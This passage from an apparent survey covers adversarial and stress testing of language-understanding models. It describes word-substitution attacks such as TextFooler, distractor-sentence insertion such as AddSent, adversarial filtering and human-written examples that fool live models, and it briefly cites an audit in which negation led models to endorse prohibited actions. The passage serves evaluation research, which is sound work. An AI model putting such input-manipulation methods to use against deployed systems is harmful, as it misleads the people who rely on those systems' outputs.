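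A model fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way can still be misled by an irrelevant negation. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) added "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 57.3% for the larger BERT model and from 90.0% to 59.0% for RoBERTa.

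They conclude that these models are fragile when an input contains strong negation words, but their other results suggest that negation causes only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered BERT's accuracy to 61.2% and RoBERTa's to 64.3%, so the negation accounts for only about four or five points of the drop. The errors also do not fit the annotation artifact that links words like "not" to contradiction, because 93% of BERT's errors were entailed pairs that it labelled as neutral.

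### Negation in 2026

Several open models still fail on negated fill-in questions much like Ettinger's. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts. Each prompt, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a …", had two possible answers, and a model was right if it gave the correct one the higher score. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would get 50%.

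Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the model's scores in the right direction, but not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favours words associated with those in the prompt, as "bird" and "fly" are. When they stopped those layers from drawing on most of the prompt, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. The second figure is slightly inflated, because it is the best result across all possible starting layers for the intervention.

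In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested both commercial and open models. They turned questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model that had answered the first correctly gave the same answer to the second. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 37.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, where the smallest gave the same answer in 60.9% of cases.

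These questions are odd enough that a person might take the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a slip and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. Vendrow and colleagues counted a similar "What isn't …" question in SQuAD 2.0 as faulty. Yoon and colleagues had annotators check a sample of the questions for grammar and clarity, but this check does not show how people would answer them.

One result does suggest a real weakness. Models tend to have a favourite answer to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals. When a question was negated, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases if its original answer was not the favourite, but in only 34.2% if it was. If the model were just ignoring the negation as a mistake in the question, we would not expect it to repeat "Paris" more often than "Madrid".

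*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

### Contrast sets

Templates and inserted negations often produce sentences that nobody would write. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test examples instead. Researchers who knew a dataset well, in most cases its original makers, took examples from its test set and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. They made the edits without looking at a model's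 answers, so that its particular mistakes would not influence their choices. Most edits took one to three minutes.

In one dataset, the task is to identify which of two events happened first. One sentence originally read "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so her selection came first. An editor changed "once" to "before", which reverses the order. Nearly all the words stay the same, so any clues in them to the old answer are now misleading.

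Besides ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report consistency:

consistency = (sets in which the model gets every example right) / (all sets)

The original example counts toward consistency too. If every edit reverses the correct answer, a model that ignores the edits has a consistency of 0, even if it gets every original right.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
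|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (is a statement for or against a claim?) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Quoref (who a word refers to) | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| DROP (counting, arithmetic, order of events) | a system built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO (everyday knowledge about time) | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

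On all ten datasets, scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. On DROP, the system's F1 was 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step, but only 47.3 when it changed the order of events.

Consistency shows what kind of errors BERT makes on the IMDb film reviews. Each set pairs an original review with an edited one that has the opposite label. If BERT's accuracy is a on the originals and b on the edited reviews, its consistency (the share of pairs in which it labels both correctly) must be at least a + b − 1, which is 0.938 + 0.842 − 1 = 78.0%. The reported 77.8% is almost exactly this minimum (the small difference could arise because the 93.8% comes from the whole test set). BERT therefore hardly ever got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly all of the roughly 22% of pairs where it failed, it must have given both reviews the same label.

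Consistency is harder to compare across datasets because a set with more examples gives a model more chances to fail. BoolQ has nearly five edited examples per set, while IMDb has only one.

The edited examples could also be harder than the originals. To check, some of the researchers answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions from each of four datasets, skipping examples they had edited themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, a reading test about applying a described cause to a new situation. On Quoref their scores fell by 6.8 points, while XLNet's fell by 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain some of the model's drop there.

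### Only the weaknesses that someone thought of

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model lacks a skill but not that it has one, because nobody can write every possible edit. The same is true of CheckList and the fill-in tests. A model that passes does not have the weakness the tester looked for, at least in the sentence patterns tested.

A second user study by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much the results depend on what testers think to check. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test BERT on recognizing duplicate questions. Six had no help, six had the list of skills, and six had both the list and the template software.

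| Average per person | No help | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs they judged worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The groups were small, but the list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. The people without help tested typos, vocabulary, synonyms and, in a few cases, roles, but none of them tested whether BERT could tell "before" from "after".

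## Hard examples made by programs

A program can generate or sort through thousands of examples and keep the ones a model gets wrong, so it can find failures that no tester thought to look for. But altering an example may change the right answer, and the test then counts a correct response as an error. Much of the value of these methods depends on how well they avoid such mistakes.

### Adding a misleading sentence

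Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of a passage and left the rest unchanged so that the right answer would stay the same. Their program, AddSent, starts with a SQuAD passage, a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", and its answer.

1. AddSent replaces names and numbers in the question with similar ones, and other nouns and adjectives with their opposites. This gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
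2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers correct the English, and other workers reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

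This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries each one on the model it is meant to fool and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one version at random and needs no access to the model.

The added sentence shares many words with the question but is irrelevant to it. Jia and Liang were testing for a weakness they call overstability, in which a model treats two sentences as equivalent even though a small change has given them different meanings. Doctored photographs exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, where a change too small for people to notice alters a model's answer.

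Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models, all older than BERT. Their average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent. In 96.6% of the new errors made by the four models they studied most closely, the answer came from the added sentence. These models also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves few words for the added sentence to share with the question.

People's F1 fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a question, and people make occasional slips. If five groups of readers each slipped on 5% of questions, at least one group would slip on 23% of them. With AddOneSent, which uses only one version, people scored 89.2. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question.

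Another of their programs, AddAny, builds a meaningless string of ten words by trying out replacements and keeping those that lower the model's score most. It reduced the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but the strings mostly worked only on the models they were built against. Strings built against a model called BiDAF cut its F1 to 4.8, while two versions of a different model still scored about 60 on them. AddSent's sentences were much more effective at lowering the scores of models they had not been chosen for, so they are better evidence of a shared weakness.

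Bowman (2021), one of GLUE's makers, compared the best of the original sixteen models with two later ones in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. His F1 figures are shown here with the human scores from 2017:

| | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017), combination of models | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT (2018), smaller version | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet (2019), smaller version | 89 | 69 | 77 |
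| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Errors on both adversarial sets roughly halved in two years. Bowman uses these figures to criticise papers that cite the 2017 results as if they described current systems. However, XLNet still lost 12 points when the passage contained a randomly chosen extra sentence, while people lost only 3.4.

The next generation of models still had this gap on some tasks. According to Meta's 2024 report, its Llama 3 models scored substantially lower on adversarial question answering, including Jia and Liang's test, than on ordinary questions, but they did about as well on an adversarial test of recognising paraphrases as on the ordinary one.

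### Replacing words with near-synonyms

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that tests for oversensitivity. It takes a text that the target model labels correctly and tries to change the model's label by replacing a few words with others of similar meaning.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the model depends on:

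importance(w) = p(correct label | text) − p(correct label | text without w)

If deleting the word changes the model's label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. Starting with the most important word, it looks up near-synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech, and uses another network to reject any that change the sentence too much. If one of the remaining words changes the model's label, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

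In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. BERT gave different labels to the hypotheses "The child is at the beach" and "The youngster is at the shore". Across 1,000 SNLI examples, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words, which is one or two words in a typical hypothesis. On short film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%.

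These are worst-case figures. The program nearly always found some replacement that changed BERT's label, but this doesn't mean that BERT fails on most rewordings. When Jin and colleagues had the program randomly choose which words to replace, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was still 59.2%.

A more serious objection is that many of the replacements change the meaning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this for NLI. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so a model that changes its label to neutral is right. They asked people to label 100 SNLI examples before and after the changes, and the labels agreed in 85% of cases. People also rated most of the altered sentences as similar to the originals.

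Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that raters should be asked whether a change preserves the meaning, rather than whether the two sentences are similar, because sentences that differ by one word can look similar and mean different things. When they asked people this question, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 that stands for "agree". In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the new version negative, which counted as an error.

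Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The program's success rate at fooling BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) supports their objection. In its human evaluation of several substitution programs, people generally disagreed that the new word kept the meaning, whichever program had chosen it.

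So the 4.0% on SNLI greatly exaggerates BERT's weakness. But the results under stricter limits do not show that BERT handles rewording well in general, because those limits also exclude some good substitutions and the program only replaces single words. Even under the stricter limits, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films".

Any search for errors will tend to collect bad examples. Let v be the share of altered examples whose right answer has changed, and e the model's error rate on the others. If the model follows the new meaning of the bad examples, the test counts each of those answers as an error, and the share of apparent errors that are false is

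v / (v + (1 − v) × e)

If v, the share of invalid examples, is 5%, then about 10% of the apparent errors are false for a model that gets half of the valid examples wrong, and 51% are false for a model that gets only 5% of them wrong. Human checking therefore matters more as models improve. Vendrow and colleagues found the same problem when they rechecked the apparent errors of the leading models of 2025.

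### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made human checking part of the procedure in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark usually called AdvGLUE. They applied 14 methods, including TextFooler, to examples from five GLUE tasks. Some methods replace words, some introduce typos such as "fo01ish", and others rearrange sentences or add an irrelevant web address.

Most of the altered examples had to pass two filters. The first was automatic and kept only examples that all three models used to build the set (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models) got wrong. It also removed any word-level example with more than 15% of its words changed. Five online workers then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the set only if at least four chose the original label.

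According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people. The details in the paper do not support this. The automatic filter had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. Of the examples that reached the workers, 30% to 40% failed because the workers did not agree on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the label they agreed on had changed. Half or more of the examples that people read therefore failed, which still supports the objection to unchecked substitutions. Typos survived the filters more often than synonyms.

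| Model (large versions) | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 (2019) | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ELECTRA (2020) | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa (2020) | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA, another BERT-type model, had the highest GLUE average of the five and lost more than 51 points, although none of the examples had been built against it. In one section of MNLI, it got only 14.6% of the adversarial pairs right, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the set consists largely of examples chosen for fooling similar models, which also makes the scores hard to interpret in absolute terms.

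The human accuracy figures for AdvGLUE also call for caution. Wang and colleagues compared one randomly chosen worker's label with the majority label and reported average accuracies of 85% to 92% on the five tasks. Since at least four of the five workers had to agree on every example, this measure should be at least 80% however hard the examples are. Testing a new group of workers would have given a better comparison with the models.

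AdvGLUE also includes examples that people wrote to fool a model, and these were harder than the ones programs altered. DeBERTa correctly answered 74.9% of the examples with typos but only 22.8% of those from ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote against live models.

### From SWAG to HellaSwag

Programs can also make a test harder by removing what a model finds easy, a method called adversarial filtering. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced it with *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the correct ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The wrong endings include "smiles with someone as the music plays".

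The right ending is the video's real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong ones, so the questions avoid the habits of human writers that give away labels in SNLI. To keep the machine's own habits from doing the same, the researchers generated 1,023 endings for each question and chose among them as follows:

1. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a group of simple classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
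3. In the second part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers easily reject with others that they find more convincing.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Workers then checked the questions and removed endings that were gibberish. People got 88% of the finished questions right, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

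BERT came out a few months later and scored 86.7%. To find out why, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed the first part of each question in *HellaSwag* and trained BERT on the endings alone. It still scored 74.8%. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because many of the generated endings are absurd by themselves, such as one about riding a horse "using a hose". But BERT still scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending, which left it little to use except word choice.

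The filter had failed because its classifiers used only simple features of style, such as length and common words, while BERT could detect much more. The researchers reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, but its accuracy on endings like SWAG's never fell below about 75%. The older language model's text was so different from human writing that BERT could recognise even its best endings. When OpenAI's first GPT model generated the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

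HellaSwag, a successor to SWAG, used GPT to write wrong endings and the larger BERT to filter them. It has 70,000 questions, some based on video captions and others on how-to articles from WikiHow. In one WikiHow question, a wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which suggests that much of what it had learned from SWAG was specific to that dataset.

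Filtering has the same fault as searching for substitutions, since an ending that fools the classifier may be a good one. Before workers checked the questions based on video captions, BERT answered 25.5% of them correctly and people only 60%. Workers then replaced the realistic wrong endings over several rounds, and the researchers kept the questions with the clearest answers. People's score rose to 94.0% and BERT's to 51.7%, so some of the difficulty had come from bad questions.

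The difficulty also depends on which model did the filtering. The larger BERT model scored 63% on a version of the WikiHow questions filtered with the smaller one. Extrapolating from the models of 2019, Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level performance on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, unless methods improved. But in 2020, Brown and colleagues reported 79.3% for GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, almost the same as the human score.

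A score of 95.3% could come from better knowledge of everyday events or from clues in the endings that the 2019 BERT could not detect. Zellers and colleagues foresaw the second possibility and proposed using the latest models to build a new dataset whenever models solved the old one. But the method needs a language model that writes endings people can recognise as wrong and other models can't, and such endings become harder to find as language models improve.

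### Deleting easy examples with AFLite

SWAG's method works only when a program can produce many wrong answers to choose from, and it has to retrain its classifiers in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a method that needs less computation and deletes whole examples from an existing dataset. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap, and the model has to choose which of two nouns fills it.

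AFLite first converts every example into a vector, using a pretrained model. For WinoGrande, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 examples, used it to produce vectors for the other 47,000, and discarded the first 6,000. The program then trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of the vectors and has each one predict the labels of the examples it did not train on. Every example gets a score:

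score(e) = times a classifier labelled e correctly / times a classifier labelled e

AFLite deletes the examples with the highest scores. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applied the method to questions about the order of events, trained 20 classifiers and deleted every example with a score above 0.8, such as one that 9 out of 10 classifiers got right.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that AFLite can remove examples with clues that nobody has identified, unlike methods that target known clues, such as giving a classifier only the hypothesis. But AFLite shares the drawbacks of filtering that Gururangan and colleagues described, because it also deletes useful examples that are just easy and can create new clues in the examples that remain. Bowman adds that the filtering can distort a model's score by an arbitrary amount, for reasons unrelated to the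 skill being tested.

### Sentence pairs on which models disagree

Another approach is to search for inputs on which two models disagree. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) does this with language models that assign probabilities to sentences. A program searches for what the paper calls controversial pairs, in which each model gives a much higher probability to a different sentence. It either picks both sentences from a large collection of text or starts with natural sentences and changes them step by step until the models disagree. People then judge which sentence is more likely to occur.

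The program does not need to know the right answer in advance, because the two models make opposite choices and one of them must disagree with people whichever sentence they prefer. On an ordinary test, similar models such as McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies give the same answer to most examples, and those examples do not help to tell them apart. Because every judgement of a controversial pair favours one model over the other, the researchers could distinguish models that otherwise seemed to match human judgements equally well.

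This method cannot find a mistake that both models make. If both models ignored word order, for example, no pair would expose it. The results also come from unusual pairs, so they don't measure how often the models differ from people on ordinary text.

### Suspected shortcuts tested by editing

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, describes a program that looks for examples where a single model's answer changes when the example is edited. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. For instance, one returns true if the hypothesis contains a word like "no", "never" or "didn't".

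For MNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the program repaired faulty code and merged near-duplicates. The program then tested how strongly each pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, repeated the test on another part, and selected ten patterns.

The program then edits the pattern out of examples to test whether the model uses it, since an association in the data does not show this. GPT-4o rewrites each example, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation between the sentences is unchanged. In an invented example, the premise is "The hall was full", and the hypothesis changes from "There was no audience" to "The hall was empty". Both hypotheses contradict the premise, but only the first contains a negation word. If such edits reliably lower the probability that the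 tested model gives to the associated label, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the model uses.

The program confirmed nine of the ten patterns for the smaller BERT and six for the smaller RoBERTa. Five of the ten appear here. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high with the pattern as without it.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop after editing | BERT | RoBERTa |
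|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | yes | no |
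| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | no | no |

Earlier work on MNLI had already identified several of these shortcuts, and the program found them without being told what to look for. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is more informative, because both models were trained on the same labelled data and only the edits reveal that they learned different things from it.

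The paper takes the last row as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The average drop of 7.4 points is almost as large as the drop for negation words, which the program did confirm. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish the effect.

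The edits were better than most edits from earlier methods. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can still change more than the pattern being tested, because the program removes patterns that occur together in a single edit. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 43 points on average, but if a comment also contained an insult such as "idiot", the edit may have removed that too. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten CivilComments patterns still affected BERT.

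The program confirmed none of the patterns it could test on film reviews, which were mostly lists of words such as "excellent" and "superb". According to the paper, this is the right result because such words are part of what the task measures. It does not mean that BERT ignores them. An edit that keeps a review positive will probably replace "excellent" with another word of praise, so BERT's answer is unlikely to change.

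The program cannot find shortcuts based on topic, tone or writing style, because every pattern has to be a short piece of code. For example, it cannot find the habits of individual writers, which Geva and colleagues detected in OpenBookQA.

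## Examples written by people to fool a live model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples to try to make a live model, called the target model, err on questions that other people answer correctly. They can use puns, local knowledge or an odd way of counting, whereas a program that edits examples can make only the kinds of change its designers built into it. If the writers see the model's answers as they work, they can also repeat whatever succeeds. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes ANLI, the best-known dataset of this kind. Some of AdvGLUE's examples come from ANLI.

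### One round of Adversarial NLI

The writers were paid online workers. Each was given a short passage as the premise and a target label. One Wikipedia passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, described in the instructions as "definitely incorrect" to make the task easier to understand. The writer typed the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The target model assigned a probability to each label and gave entailment the highest, so the writer had fooled it. The writer then explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.

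If the model had answered correctly, the writer would have tried another hypothesis for the same passage and label. The limit was five tries in round 1 and ten in later rounds.

The model's answer is an error only if the writer's label is right, so other workers checked the label. Two workers labelled each pair that had fooled the model, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. For the pair about melee weapons, two checkers chose contradiction and one chose neutral. Neutral is a defensible answer, because the passage doesn't say that a melee weapon is useless at a distance. Nie and colleagues discarded a pair if the checkers did not support the writer's label, and paid writers a bonus for each confirmed error.

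At the end of each round, the development and test sets contained only confirmed model errors. The training set also included the examples that the model had labelled correctly, which nobody checked. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the old and new data and used it as the target for the next round. From round 2 on, the target was a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random seeds. The program picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

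| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model (large versions) | BERT (2018) | RoBERTa (2019), several copies | RoBERTa (2019), several copies |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
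| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The validated model error rate is the share of all submitted examples that the target model got wrong and other people confirmed as correctly labelled. It more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but the target changed from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa and also gained new training data, so the drop does not show how much the data helped. Rounds 2 and 3 allow a cleaner comparison on passages from Wikipedia, where the rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. The overall rate rose slightly because the new kinds of text in round 3 were harder for the model.

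The average number of tries also went up, though some of that increase may come from the higher limit.

As with examples made by programs, checking mattered more as the models improved. The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only about half in the later rounds. Real errors became rarer, while unconfirmed errors stayed at roughly 9% to 11% of all submissions.

### BERT's zero and the scores that followed

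| Model (large versions) | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | all, including ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | all, including ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | all, including ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | all, including ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

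BERT scored 0.0% in round 1 because the test set contains only pairs that this same model got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got nearly half of them right.

In rounds 2 and 3, the target models were not guaranteed to score zero, because each pair had fooled only the copy that the program happened to pick. Even so, RoBERTa models with the same training as the targets scored 19.3% in round 2 and 20.4% in round 3, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, which suggests that the copies shared most of the mistakes the writers found.

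Training on all the data raised RoBERTa's score to 73.8% in round 1 but only to 48.9% and 44.4% in rounds 2 and 3. A RoBERTa trained and tested without the premises scored 46.3% and 42.8% in those two rounds (last row of the table), so the premises added only 2.6 and 1.6 points. With 1,000 and 1,200 test pairs, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.5 points. The premises therefore helped RoBERTa very little in rounds 2 and 3, whereas on MNLI they added 31 points.

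ANLI's hypotheses contain clues to the label too, since hypothesis-only scores of 42.8% to 49.7% are well above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues instead take these results to mean that the test pairs are very hard, and they describe hypothesis-only models as performing poorly on them. The clues differ from those in SNLI and MNLI, because a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on those two datasets scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on ANLI, no better than guessing. This difference makes sense because the target models had also trained on SNLI and MNLI, so a writer whose hypothesis carried a familiar clue would have had less chance of fooling them, but the procedure did not stop writers from developing new habits.

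Some of the clues may again have come from the habits of individual writers. Nie and colleagues used the work of certain writers only for testing. When trained on all the available data, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole ANLI test set and 49.7% on the part by those writers. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible. But before RoBERTa trained on ANLI, it scored 31.1% on the whole set and 31.4% on that part, so those writers' pairs were not inherently harder. A few points of the improvement probably came from learning the habits of particular writers, the effect that Geva and colleagues had found in OpenBookQA.

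The choice of target model also affects how models compare. RoBERTa beat BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by 16 in round 1, where writers had tried to fool BERT. Its lead was less than a point in rounds 2 and 3, where they had tried to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, beat both models in those rounds.

### What the writers exploited

Nie and colleagues had an expert sort 500 development pairs from each round by the type of inference they required. Williams, Thrush and Kiela extended this to all 3,200 development pairs in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020). One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging each pair with the kinds of inference a reader needs to reach the label, and a pair could have several tags. A second linguist tagged 200 of the pairs, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about the broad types.

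| Type of inference | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | Nobody can reach the sea directly from Rwanda | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Basic: word meaning, negation, comparison, "and" and "or" | Someone "laid waste to" a journalist who was assassinated | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | A film from 1978 is 41 years old (in 2019) | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
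| Tricky: wordplay, reordering, what a text implies | The initials of Margaret Astrid Lindholm Ogden can be rearranged to spell "loam" | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reference: who or what a name or pronoun stands for | "Guty" is Sammy Gutierrez | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

Most pairs depended on something the passage does not state. In one from round 3, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows because people can't chant a name without having one in mind, but the model answered "neutral". The writer guessed that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.

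The share of pairs that depend on numbers halved in round 3, and the figures from Williams and colleagues suggest this was because the new passages contained fewer numbers. Over the three rounds together, 39.7% of the pairs based on Wikipedia depended on numbers, against 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction. Given the shares in rounds 1 and 2, which both used Wikipedia, this implies a share of about 40% for the Wikipedia pairs in round 3, so numbers fooled the model about as often as before on those passages. Williams and colleagues had expected a decline because a model trained on one round's number problems should get better at them, and writers would then move on to other things. But the share fell by only 2.3 percentage points between rounds 1 and 2, which could be chance.

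It is also hard to say which type of inference was most difficult. Williams and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the correct label and concluded that reference was the hardest type overall, followed by tricky inferences and outside knowledge. For one of the RoBERTa targets from round 3, the average was 0.52 on numbers and 0.41 on reference. But many of the number pairs come from round 1, which this model had trained for. Within round 3, its averages for the five types ranged from 0.20 to 0.25, and numbers had the lowest. The writers found mistakes in every type of inference, often in pairs that combined several types.

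The labels are mostly sound. The linguist disagreed with between 2.2% and 3.3% of them, depending on the round, and found that roughly another 3% of pairs could take more than one label. A few labels have gone out of date. One passage describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label, entailment, was correct in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current date should answer "contradiction", which is scored as an error.

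### Reading comprehension, sentiment and hate speech

Researchers soon used the same method for other tasks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe three of these projects.

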